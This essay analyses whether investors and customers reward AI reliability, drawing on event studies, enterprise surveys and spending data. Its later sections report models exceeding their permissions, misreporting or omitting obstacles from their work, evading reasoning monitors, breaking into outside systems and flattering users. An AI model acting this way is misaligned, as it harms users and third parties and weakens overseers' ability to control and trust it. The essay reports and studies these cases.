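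On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Most people learned of the dragging only on 24 October, when California suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of withholding video of that part of the accident.

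GM's shares fell 2.3% that day while the S&P 500 rose 0.7%, which suggests an abnormal return of about −3%, or $1.2 billion. However, GM had also reported its quarterly results that morning and withdrawn its profit forecast because of a strike. The strikers walked out of another large GM factory the same day. Daily returns can't separate the effects of these events. Measuring returns from 2 October wouldn't help, because investors did not yet know the worst of what had happened.

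Cruise soon halted all its driverless services. On 29 November GM's shares rose 9.4% when it announced a $10 billion share buyback, a higher dividend and deep cuts in spending on Cruise. The buyback probably explains most of the rise, but the cuts clearly did not alarm investors. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. As with the 737 MAX, the failure became very expensive after regulators took the product out of service.

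### What investors pay for speed

Investors respond more consistently to news about what AI can do than to news about its failures. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that firms whose shares move closely with AI stocks earned higher returns than firms whose shares don't, and that the difference was greater around major model releases.

New AI capabilities can lower the share prices of other companies. *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, 2026) reports that shares in the publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell when Anthropic introduced a tool for legal work in early February 2026. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) includes a small event study of 31 firms around further Anthropic news on 24 February, in which the steepest falls were among firms that make their money from old computer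 systems, which AI could help customers replace. The evidence is exploratory, and trading volume also roughly doubled in the comparison group, so other factors may also have moved the shares.

Microsoft's shares fell 2.2% on 10 November 2026 after Anthropic launched a competitor to Excel, as IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Stock Slides Over 3%* reports. Three days later, on the first full trading day after a Microsoft outage began, they hardly moved. The comparison is rough because it doesn't adjust for movements in the wider market, but investors seem at first to have worried more about a rival's new product than about the failure of Microsoft's existing ones.

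On Saturday, September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk said they agreed. The Korea Times' *Global AI stocks fall as industry chiefs call for slowing development* reports that on Monday the Nasdaq 100 fell 1.2% in early trading and the Philadelphia chip index fell 5.1%. Shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell by as much as 13.2% in Tokyo.

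The American shares that fell most were those of firms that supply the AI boom. Micron, which makes memory chips, fell 6%, and GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, fell 7.4%. These companies sell more when developers train and run larger models, so they would get fewer orders if the AI race slowed.

Simple arithmetic shows why investors care so much about growth. If a company will pay its owners D next year, the payments will grow for ever at a rate g, and investors require a return r, its shares are worth

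V = D / (r − g).

If investors discount future payments at 10% a year and expect them to grow at 8% a year forever, the company is worth 50 times next year's payment. A failure that wipes out that payment but leaves growth unchanged reduces the company's value by about 2%. If expected growth drops from 8% to 7.9%, its value falls by almost 5%. Real companies don't grow at 8% forever, but when a share's price depends mostly on distant profits, a slight, lasting slowdown can still reduce it more than a product failure that doesn't affect growth.

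There were other reasons for shares to fall that Monday. Altman had also said that OpenAI would not go public this year, which may explain much of SoftBank's loss. Bond yields were at their highest in years, and cheaper Chinese models were putting pressure on prices. The investor Michael Burry dismissed the warnings as cover for slowing growth. Any investors who sold because they agreed with him were expecting weaker demand, not that developers would hold back. The reported figures also come from early trading, before investors had a full day to respond.

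Even if the call for a slowdown caused the whole fall, it would show only that investors value rapid development, not how they value reliability. No product had failed, and no company had offered customers a more dependable but less capable system. Amodei was also proposing that all the companies slow down, whereas a single firm that delays a model to fix its faults might lose customers to rivals during the delay and win others afterwards. To measure the effects of such a delay, researchers would need to compare the firm's share price with its rivals' when it announced the delay, then follow its sales.

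Strong demand for Anthropic's shares two months later is a reason not to read too much into the September sell-off. Amodei had publicly argued for slowing down, yet when Anthropic went public in November, investors ordered about six times the number of shares on offer, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). On the day of the listing, he promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems were safe, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. Investors may have accepted a slower pace in exchange for a safer business, or they may have doubted that competition would allow a slower pace. Deutsche Bank took the second view in September, finding it hard to imagine firms stepping back while their rivals pushed ahead.

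### Putting a price on the developers themselves

An event study needs a share price, which the best-known AI developers didn't have until late 2026. A private company's value becomes visible only when it raises money, which may be months and several new models after a failure. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private in July and August 2026, when the public learned that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

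Researchers could look at the developers' listed backers instead, but the effect would be hard to detect. Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic's outstanding shares and Google about 13%, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 21% after $107.3 billion IPO breaks record*. At the closing price on Anthropic's first day of trading, Amazon's stake was worth about $190 billion. If a failure reduced Anthropic's value by 5%, Amazon would lose about $9.5 billion, or roughly 0.5% of its own value of about $2 trillion. If Amazon's abnormal return typically varies by 1.5% a day, a researcher would need about 36 such failures to detect the effect.

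A serious failure at Anthropic could move a backer's shares in either direction. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's investors, customers and distributors, but they also compete with it. A failure would reduce the value of Google's stake but might bring customers to Google's own models. The July incidents also came around the time large technology companies report quarterly results, which usually move their shares by much more than half a percent.

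One of these developers, Anthropic, has had a daily market price since it went public on 19 November 2026. It sold shares at $83. They opened at $111.50 and closed that day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.27 trillion based on shares outstanding. By the close on 24 November they had fallen to $81.90. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* describes the drop as part of a wider technology sell-off and mentions concerns about stretched valuations, data-centre costs and rising interest rates. Because the shares can fall almost 16% in three trading days for reasons like these, researchers will have to allow for large ordinary movements when they measure the effect of an AI failure.

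The usual event-study method won't work for Anthropic failures that happen before about December 2027, because estimating a share's normal behaviour the way Pozo and Schroeder did takes 250 trading days ending 11 days before the event. Researchers can use a shorter period, but the benchmark will be less precise. Insiders will also be free to sell more of their shares in stages around the company's first earnings reports. The effect of a failure that comes to light in those weeks will be hard to separate from the effects of earnings and of extra shares on the market.

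A stock market listing doesn't guarantee a penalty for unreliability. The Straits Times put Anthropic's value at about 40 times its sales over the previous year, so most of its share price depended on future growth. The shares would fall 5% only if investors expected the company to lose more than $60 billion in future profits, perhaps because they thought large customers would leave. OpenAI, the obvious comparison, doesn't plan to go public before 2027, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*.

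### When AI news moves the benchmark

Event studies subtract the market's movement because they assume it is unrelated to the failure. That assumption may be wrong for AI companies. Johannesson and colleagues use the example of Intel, which announced a long delay to its next generation of chips in July 2020. Shares in its rival AMD rose, which would raise any industry index that included AMD. An event study using such an index would then predict a rise for Intel as well, and so overstate Intel's abnormal loss. If bad news lowers rivals' shares instead, the index falls too, and the study understates the loss.

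Suppose a failure truly changes a firm's value by e and its rivals' by s, the firm has weight w in the index, and the rest of the index consists of its rivals. The failure moves the index by we + (1 − w)s, so the measured abnormal return is

e − β[we + (1 − w)s].

The table shows the results for a hypothetical firm that loses 10% of its value, has a β of 1.2 and makes up 5% of the index.

| Effect on rivals | Movement of the index | Measured abnormal return |
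|---|---|---|
| They gain 2% | +1.4% | −11.7% |
| None | −0.5% | −9.4% |
| They lose 4% | −4.3% | −4.8% |

In the last row, the estimate omits more than half of the loss. If an AI accident makes investors fear regulation of the whole industry, an event study could therefore find a small effect even though the firm's shareholders lost a lot. Those shareholders bear the full 10% loss whatever happens to other companies, so the abnormal return understates their reason to want a more reliable product.

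News about another company can distort the benchmark too. On 23 November 2026 Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive and its shares rose 31%. The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq 100 had their biggest gains since April 2025, but Anthropic's shares missed the rally. If Anthropic had disclosed a minor failure that day, an analyst using a standard model would have attributed the gap between its shares and the index to the failure.

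Johannesson and colleagues suggest checking the result against other benchmarks, leaving out the affected rivals, or measuring price movements within the day. Each helps with only part of the problem. An index without AI companies excludes the failure's effect on rivals, but it can't correct for unrelated AI news, such as a change in chip prices or a new Chinese model. Prices in the minutes after an announcement are less likely to reflect other news, but investors may need weeks to learn what went wrong and which company was responsible.

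## What buyers of AI systems choose

A developer loses sales over an unreliable model only if customers react, and many buyers say reliability matters to them. In CrewAI's *Agentic AI Reaches Tipping Point*, a survey of 500 executives at large firms, 34% named security and governance as their main criterion for choosing an agent platform, 30% ease of integration, and 24% reliability and performance. Caylent's *98% of Enterprise Leaders Would Let AI Agents Run Production* (2026) reports that 83% of 200 senior leaders thought guardrails mattered at least as much as model intelligence for speeding up adoption.

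Both sponsors sell agent software or services, and neither asked buyers what they would give up. CrewAI's "reliability and performance" category combines the two sides of the trade-off. In Caylent's survey, 93.5% of respondents also found it acceptable for agents to act on their own in live systems. How firms use their existing models is better evidence.

### Replacing a model that is already in use

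*Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) describes an October 2026 survey in which the technology news site VentureBeat questioned people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of the respondents, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working system during the past year while keeping the application around it. Of that group, 70% said the change took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, 36% said it took more than a month, and only 13% said it took almost no effort.

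The new model did as well as the old one or better in 55% of cases. In the other 45%, the company either had to rework the application after performance dropped or went back to the original model. So about a fifth of all respondents worked at a company where a new model had disappointed.

These percentages are rough because respondents to VentureBeat's surveys are volunteers. The August survey in the same series had 169 qualifying respondents (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). If October's survey was a similar size, about 80 of its respondents had seen a model replaced, and chance alone could move the 70% by ten percentage points in either direction.

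Replacing a model takes a long time because engineers fit the rest of the application to it. They write instructions, tools and tests that suit one model, and another may respond to them differently. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the software company Box, told VentureBeat that executives often assume a newer model will give better results, but that it often doesn't. PayPal fine-tuned a small model for its shopping agent by training it further on the company's own examples. It later decided to fine-tune less, partly because it would have to repeat the work for every new model.

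VentureBeat did not ask why companies had changed models. Some may have wanted fewer failures, and others lower prices or more capability.

### Switching costs help stable models and unreliable ones

Suppose switching models costs $60,000 in engineering and has a 55% chance of working as intended. A buyer should attempt it only if the new model would be worth at least $109,000 more than the old one over its expected period of use. Buyers may therefore keep a dependable model when a rival releases a more capable one. But they may also keep an unreliable model even if its extra failures cost them up to $109,000.

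Klein and Leffler's theory of reputation helps show which effect is larger. In the earlier example, a seller with a 30% yearly chance of losing its customers regardless of quality needed a premium of 0.50 to stay honest. If switching costs reduce that chance to 10%, the premium falls to 0.17, because the seller has more future business to protect. That assumes every customer leaves within a year if quality drops. If only one in five does, the premium rises to 0.83. In this example, switching costs encourage reliability only if more than a third of customers leave within a year of a drop in quality.

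Buyers can limit their dependence on one supplier. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports that companies in another VentureBeat survey ran a median of three platforms for coordinating agents, partly to avoid lock-in and partly because they didn't fully trust any vendor's security. Okta, which sells software for managing logins, found that the share of its customers using a single AI provider fell by 1.2 percentage points between May and June 2026.

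A company that already has accounts with several providers can keep an old application on its current model and build the next one on a rival's. A provider with an unreliable model may therefore keep most of its current revenue but win less new business, much as CrowdStrike kept its customers after its outage but grew more slowly for several quarters.

### How businesses make a system more predictable

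The simplest way to keep an AI system's behavior stable is to keep using the same model. Providers sell dated model versions, which stay the same until the provider retires them. Help Net Security's *Your enterprise AI footprint is about three times bigger* (2026) reports data from Snyk, a security vendor, on 3,044 corporate software environments. Companies in the data often ran established models in production instead of the latest ones. Open-weight models give a company more control, because it can download the model's files and run them itself, so no provider can change or withdraw the model. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) lists control among their attractions, along with lower prices and easier fine-tuning.

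A fixed version still doesn't give the same answer every time, as Rabanser and colleagues' tests of consistency showed. Fixing the version only keeps the pattern of errors from changing suddenly, so last month's tests remain informative.

Companies can also give the system easier work. Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, sends repeated, well-defined jobs to small, specially trained models and open-ended ones to larger models. News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) describes a survey of 501 American business leaders by the consultancy Deloitte. Only 15% had deployed coordinated agents at scale, and many of these used them for low-risk, low-return tasks. For 70% of leaders, being unable to trust and govern agents was a barrier. Deloitte sells advice on such problems, but the result suggests that unreliability limits how much work customers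 give AI systems, even when they keep using them.

Human approval costs more but lets the system attempt harder work. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on a VentureBeat survey of 140 people in August 2026. Among those whose companies deploy autonomous agents, 42% expected to keep human approval for changes to live systems for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July. Respondents were self-selected and differed between the two months, so the doubling probably overstates the change. Still, among people with the final say over AI purchases, the share that allowed or planned to allow changes without human approval also fell, from 88% to 61%.

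In the same survey, 61% of respondents whose companies test AI before deploying it had seen at least one agent or feature pass the tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year.

### Having the model write code instead

Campfire, which makes accounting software, has a language model write a program that does the accounts. An October 2026 article in Observer, written from inside the company, gives the example of assigning the same Uber charge to an expense category 500 times. A language model might sometimes choose a different category, while a program applies the same rule to the same data each time.

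This doesn't necessarily reduce the average number of errors. A model that classifies each charge correctly 99.5% of the time will average 2.5 errors in 500 charges, with only an 8% chance of making none. Suppose the model instead writes one rule for all 500 charges, and the rule is correct 95% of the time. If a wrong rule misclassifies every charge, the average is 25 errors. But an accountant can check one rule much more easily than 500 separate decisions. If the check catches nine in ten bad rules, the average falls to 2.5, and if it catches 99 in 100, it falls to 0.25.

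The article also says that newer models sometimes did worse on customers' work, and that Campfire once went back to an earlier model. It claims that a small open-source model Campfire trained for accounting is slightly more accurate than the leading commercial models and costs about 2% as much to run. Campfire profits if readers believe that specialised accounting software beats a general model, and the article gives no test data to support these claims. The argument for code doesn't depend on them, because anyone can run a program twice and compare the results.

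Companies get this predictability mostly through the work of their own engineers and reviewers, so little of what they spend on it goes to the model provider. The provider may even earn less, because a finished program can process thousands of charges without calling the model again. A company can therefore profit from reliability while its provider has little reason to offer more of it.

### When the most capable model does worst

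The best-documented case of a weaker model doing better comes from a master's project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Teo, one of the project's two researchers, described it in *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice*, published by the World Economic Forum. The researchers worked with a company that processes more than $75 billion in supplier invoices a year. They built a system of agents that resolves invoice errors or passes them to a person.

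The researchers ran four configurations on the same 44 test invoices and measured accuracy, computing use and time. The premium configuration, with the strongest reasoning model and a premium model for reading documents, resolved 91% without human help. A budget configuration resolved 95%, and a mid-priced one all 44. The fourth configuration kept the premium reasoning model but used a cheaper model to read documents. It used about 68% more computing per invoice than the premium configuration because the reasoning model had to clean up messier text first.

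Every failure came from checking for duplicate invoices, where the system had to weigh five competing rules. Teo attributes this to the strongest model hedging on borderline matches that a simpler one flagged. Adding a supervisor that could send work back for another attempt made the system slower and no more accurate.

The gap between 91% and 100% is only four invoices. If two equally good configurations differed on four invoices, all four would favour the same one about one time in eight. The test invoices had clearly defined errors, and Teo accepts that the harder cases people struggle with might favour a system that can try again. Those cases might also favour the model that hedges, because asking a person is often the right decision on an ambiguous invoice, even though it counts as a failure in a test of how many invoices the system resolves alone.

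Two other tests favour the stronger models. *Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing* (2025) is closer to Teo's, because it measured how accurately models read invoices and receipts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate on all three of its datasets, with scores from 87% to 96.5%. Among Google's weaker models, accuracy didn't always rise with size, since the smallest version read receipts better than the middle one.

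*The More the Better?* (2026) gave models 300 financial memos to review, of which 279 had defects.

| Model working alone | Defective memos fully caught, of 279 | Clean memos wrongly flagged, of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 94 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 157 | 3 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 174 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 275 | 0 |

Sonnet 5.5, the strongest model in the table, caught nearly everything without a false alarm. Running the weaker Haiku 5.5 three times and accepting a flag from any run raised its total to 234 but also led it to flag three clean memos. A buyer could not have made up for Haiku 5.5's weakness just by running it more often.

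These results are compatible with Teo's. His configurations all did well on a task with clear rules, so extra capability made little difference, while the memos were too hard for most of the smaller models. A company can't tell from a model's general ranking which of these tasks its own work resembles, so it has to test the models on that work.

### How quickly businesses adopt the strongest models

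Spending data show that many businesses choose not to buy the strongest model available. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* tracks purchases by American companies that use Ramp's expense software. By Ramp's account, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the best-performing model on the market when it was released. In its first month, it made up 11.4% of businesses' spending with Anthropic and 6% of the tokens (the fragments of text that providers charge for) they bought from the company. OpenAI's top model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cost about half as much and made up 25% of the tokens they bought from OpenAI.

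Ramp concludes in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* that businesses had reached the limit of what they would pay for performance. The share of tokens going to frontier models, the most capable tier, had fallen to 45% from a peak of 53% in August. Some companies had made cheaper models the default for all staff. In *Model release exhaustion*, Tunguz expects each new leading model to win less business than the one before. He is an investor, and Ramp sells a tool for controlling AI spending, so both have a commercial interest in the subject.

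Buyers still spend most of their money on frontier models, whose share of spending rose from 67.7% to 69.5% in October (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). Those who choose a cheaper model may do so because it is good enough, not because it is more reliable, and none of these figures separates the two motives. To show that customers pay for predictability, a researcher would need to find them choosing a more predictable model at the same or a higher price.

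Anthropic's growth in early 2026 suggests that businesses will tolerate a good deal of unreliability. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* reports that 34.4% of businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic in April, compared with 32.3% for OpenAI, even though users were complaining loudly about outages and declining quality. The share of businesses paying each company also rose in July and August, despite news of the break-ins by both companies' agents. OpenAI's share rose by only 0.23 and 0.09 percentage points, so the news may have put off some new customers. Most victims were outsiders, and customers whose own systems still worked had little direct reason to leave.

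### Anthropic's slower third quarter

Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter of 2026, to $17 billion, after growing 144% in the second, according to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth*. Zvi Mowshowitz, of the newsletter thezvi, links the slowdown to a "rough patch" in how well Anthropic's models worked in practice compared with their rivals. He says people disliked three successive versions of Claude Opus, that Fable's data-retention rules caused problems, and that OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer.

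If he is right, businesses can punish a company for a disappointing model within months. But the fall in the growth rate makes the slowdown look larger than it was. Mint's *Anthropic says it is profitable* puts first-quarter revenue at $4.7 billion to $4.8 billion, so Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by nearly $7 billion in the second quarter and about $5.5 billion in the third.

There are other explanations too. Business Standard's *Anthropic's revenue rises 45% to $16.8 billion in Q3 ahead of IPO* notes that Meta and Microsoft, both large customers, had expanded their use of in-house tools, and that Anthropic had cut its prices. Anthropic had also reduced sales for distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's outputs. Those sales made up 5–7% of revenue, so losing all of them would have lowered quarterly growth by only about 5–7 percentage points.

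"Practical model quality" covers more than reliability. A customer who left for Astra may have wanted fewer mistakes or a model that could do harder work. Astra's arrival coincided with a quick shift in spending. Marshall reports that in the week of 7 September, users of OpenRouter spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time since February 2024. OpenRouter lets developers choose among many models, and its users are mostly developers and individuals, who can change models more easily than a large company can.

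Mowshowitz expected a better Opus model, released in late September, to restore Anthropic's growth. But in October, businesses on Ramp increased their spending on Anthropic's tokens by just 0.5%, compared with 2.1% for OpenAI's. One month of data from one payment company isn't conclusive, but if quality caused the slowdown, improving it didn't immediately restore the lost growth.

### What consumers reward

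Consumers rarely test a model on a set of tasks, so developers learn what consumers like from their ratings and how much they use the product. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter users excessively. In examples that spread online, it praised absurd business ideas. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update within three days.

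The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and OpenAI believed this had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

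Users rate an answer by how they feel when it arrives, often long before they know whether it was any good. Suppose half of all business plans are sound, and a model approves 95% of the sound ones and 30% of the others. A plan it approves then has a 76% chance of being sound. If a new version approves 95% of both kinds, a plan it approves has a 50% chance of being sound, the same as any other plan, so its advice is worthless. But more users hear good news, so the ratings may well go up.

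OpenAI reversed the update quickly because the flattery was so obvious that people noticed and mocked it. A milder version might have kept its good ratings and remained in use. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users demanded the old model back, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. Some wanted predictability because they had built routines around GPT-4o. Others missed its warmth, and satisfying them could mean bringing back some of the flattery.

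### The cost of an error to different buyers

Programmers can catch most errors before anyone else is affected, so a failure usually costs them far less than the threshold at which System B became a better choice than System A. They are also the most important customers. Kharazian estimates that engineering teams account for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department, and that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. Most of the businesses in that 1% are in technology, finance and technical services. Providers therefore earn most from buyers who can tolerate a fairly high error rate in exchange for capability.

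Customer-service teams have more to lose from an error, because the customer sees it first. Their share of spending rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian expects them to favour cheap, fast models, which can work well if the questions are routine and a person handles the rest. These buyers may give up capability, but many of them would do so for the lower price alone.

Accountants and others who move money have the strongest reason to pay for reliability, and firms such as Campfire serve them by limiting what the model decides. The model's provider gains from these buyers only if a more reliable model lets them give it work they now reserve for people or ordinary software. A bad answer may do a consumer no harm, or it may ruin their business. The consumers with the most to lose can't easily tell in advance which answers are bad, so their choices give a developer little reason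 to prevent the errors that matter most to them.

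## What AI developers did when a capable model proved unreliable

Customers have put only limited pressure on AI developers to make their models more reliable, yet several developers delayed or restricted their models in the summer and autumn of 2026. The clearest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October, a month or two after its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved the launch because the model fell short in safety tests.

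### The faults in GPT-6.1 Astra

*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. It was also less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, or stopping before a difficult task is finished. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in tests it sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, so GPT-6.1 Astra reversed some of that improvement.

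*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." In this case the trade-off was between persistence and obedience. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain finds it difficult to keep an agent within its permissions while still letting it push through obstacles.

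Suppose an agent meets an obstacle in 20 of every 100 tasks. In 15 of those tasks the user would be glad for it to find a workaround, but in the other 5 the only workaround is something the user has forbidden. An agent that always uses a workaround completes 15 more tasks than one that always stops, but breaks the user's rules 5 times. It is the better product only if a violation does less than three times as much harm as a completed task does good. That may be true for someone having a draft edited, but not for someone whose agent can change a live database. An agent that could recognise the forbidden workarounds would avoid this trade-off. OpenAI planned to look for the cause of the problem while it continued to refine the underlying model.

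OpenAI did release a cheaper GPT-6.1 model that week. It upgraded its Sol line to GPT-6.1 at its developer conference on 29 September, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex'e Getirdi*. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). That was a fifth of the price of GPT-6 Astra.

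Sol doesn't clearly match System B, the less capable but more reliable system in the earlier example. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol only the week before, so the line already existed and wasn't a replacement for the shelved model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the next Sol as an efficient model for everyday work. A customer who chose Sol may simply have wanted to pay less.

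### What the delay cost OpenAI

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. GPT-6.1 Astra had been due in October, so customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned for a better Astra.

Competitors moved ahead in the meantime. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten GPT-6 Astra on some coding benchmarks before GPT-6.2 Astra appeared. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had launched at a lower price and scored higher on a general index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 on that index, above Carbon's 60 but below Fable 5.2's 65.

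The delay doesn't seem to have driven customers away. In October, when OpenAI had meant to release GPT-6.1 Astra, businesses on Ramp increased their spending on OpenAI's tokens faster than on Anthropic's. They might have spent even more if the new model had been available, but OpenAI could still sell them GPT-6 Astra, so it gave up only a few weeks of extra revenue from an upgrade. A developer whose only product had these faults would have had much more to lose by withholding it.

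It is less clear how far OpenAI had fixed the problem. According to the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But they were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work", as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Inaccurate reporting was one of the two faults for which OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

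GPT-6.2 may still have been far more honest than GPT-6.1. OpenAI may also have accepted somewhat worse reporting because the model stayed within its scope, or relaxed its standard once competitors were ahead. Scores for GPT-6.1 Astra on the same tests would help distinguish between these possibilities.

### Whether customers were the reason

The faults in GPT-6.1 Astra would have affected paying customers directly. OpenAI had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, where people would have given it long tasks and relied on its account of the results. Jain's explanation also concerned how the model communicates with users. OpenAI was competing hard with Anthropic for business customers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

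But OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. Its agents had broken into other organisations' systems in July, and officials and the press were watching for more incidents. If GPT-6.1 Astra had done damage after launch, a plaintiff could have used OpenAI's own test results to argue that the company knew of the danger. Sam Altman had also endorsed a slower pace of development two weeks earlier, which would have made a risky launch embarrassing.

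All of these motives favour shelving the model, so the decision alone doesn't show which one mattered most. A developer's other actions would differ depending on the motive.

| Main reason for withholding a model | What the developer would probably do |
|---|---|
| Fear of losing customers | Offer it to buyers who check its work and can undo its mistakes |
| Fear of lawsuits | Offer it to businesses that accept the risk by contract |
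| Government pressure | Release it largely unchanged once officials lose interest |
| Employees' objections | Release it when critics inside the company drop their opposition or leave |
| The leaders' own convictions | Keep it off the market even as rivals pull ahead, and restrict its use inside the company |

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from everyone, including the programmers who review their agents' code before using it. Programmers tolerate many errors in exchange for capability, so this is some evidence that customer preferences weren't the only reason. But a model that misreports its actions makes review harder, so even programmers might have disliked it. The delay was too short to be much of a test of OpenAI's convictions. Holding a model back for a year while competitors sold something similar would be a better test.

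When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it sold the model widely but limited its strongest cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The model could potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems. Some customers would have paid for that ability, and most of the harm would have fallen on the people they attacked. Fear of lawsuits, government action or the harm itself can therefore explain the restriction, but customers' demand for reliability can't.

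### Pauses in training

Pressure from customers is also a poor explanation for OpenAI's training pauses. In August, after the July break-ins, it suspended some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until the 28th. It paused again after 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to be working offline reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped that training run about two and a half hours later. It then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

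By 17 November OpenAI had resumed training with the models' internet access cut off, so the second pause, which Bloomberg calls brief, lasted less than two months. The new restriction may make the models somewhat less capable if they get less practice on live websites.

No customer was using the agent that reached the chatbot, and no product had failed. The share of businesses paying OpenAI had kept rising in July and August, despite news of the earlier and much more serious break-ins. OpenAI therefore had little reason to expect to lose many sales over the September incident, though some business customers might have worried about buying from a company that couldn't contain its own agents. It had better reason to fear a lawsuit from the next organisation its agents entered, or a government order to stop, and its staff may have feared an accident they couldn't contain.

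Anthropic and Meta slowed down too. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks in August, after finding that its own models had breached outside organisations during testing. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He was arguing that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, so he had a reason to present Meta as able to restrain itself. Outsiders would need to know what the model had done wrong, and whether it would have harmed users or other people, to judge whether customers caused Meta's delay.

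Pausing training is expensive for a developer that has already committed to paying for computers. Anthropic owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes. That averages roughly $1 billion a week. A pause wouldn't waste all of that money, because Anthropic could use many of the same chips to serve customers, but it would still lose time to competitors, which may matter more than the money.

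### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop developing more powerful models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. It removed that promise from its policy in February 2026. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the new policy relies on safety goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself against.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it no longer made sense for the company to bind itself "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that the world would be no safer if one company paused while the rest continued, and described the change as a renewed commitment to safety.

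The promise had also become far more expensive to keep. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise. In May 2026 investors valued the company at $965 billion, according to a CNBC report cited in Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. A pause that cost the company a tenth of its value would have cost about $400 million at the earlier valuation and almost $100 billion at the later one.

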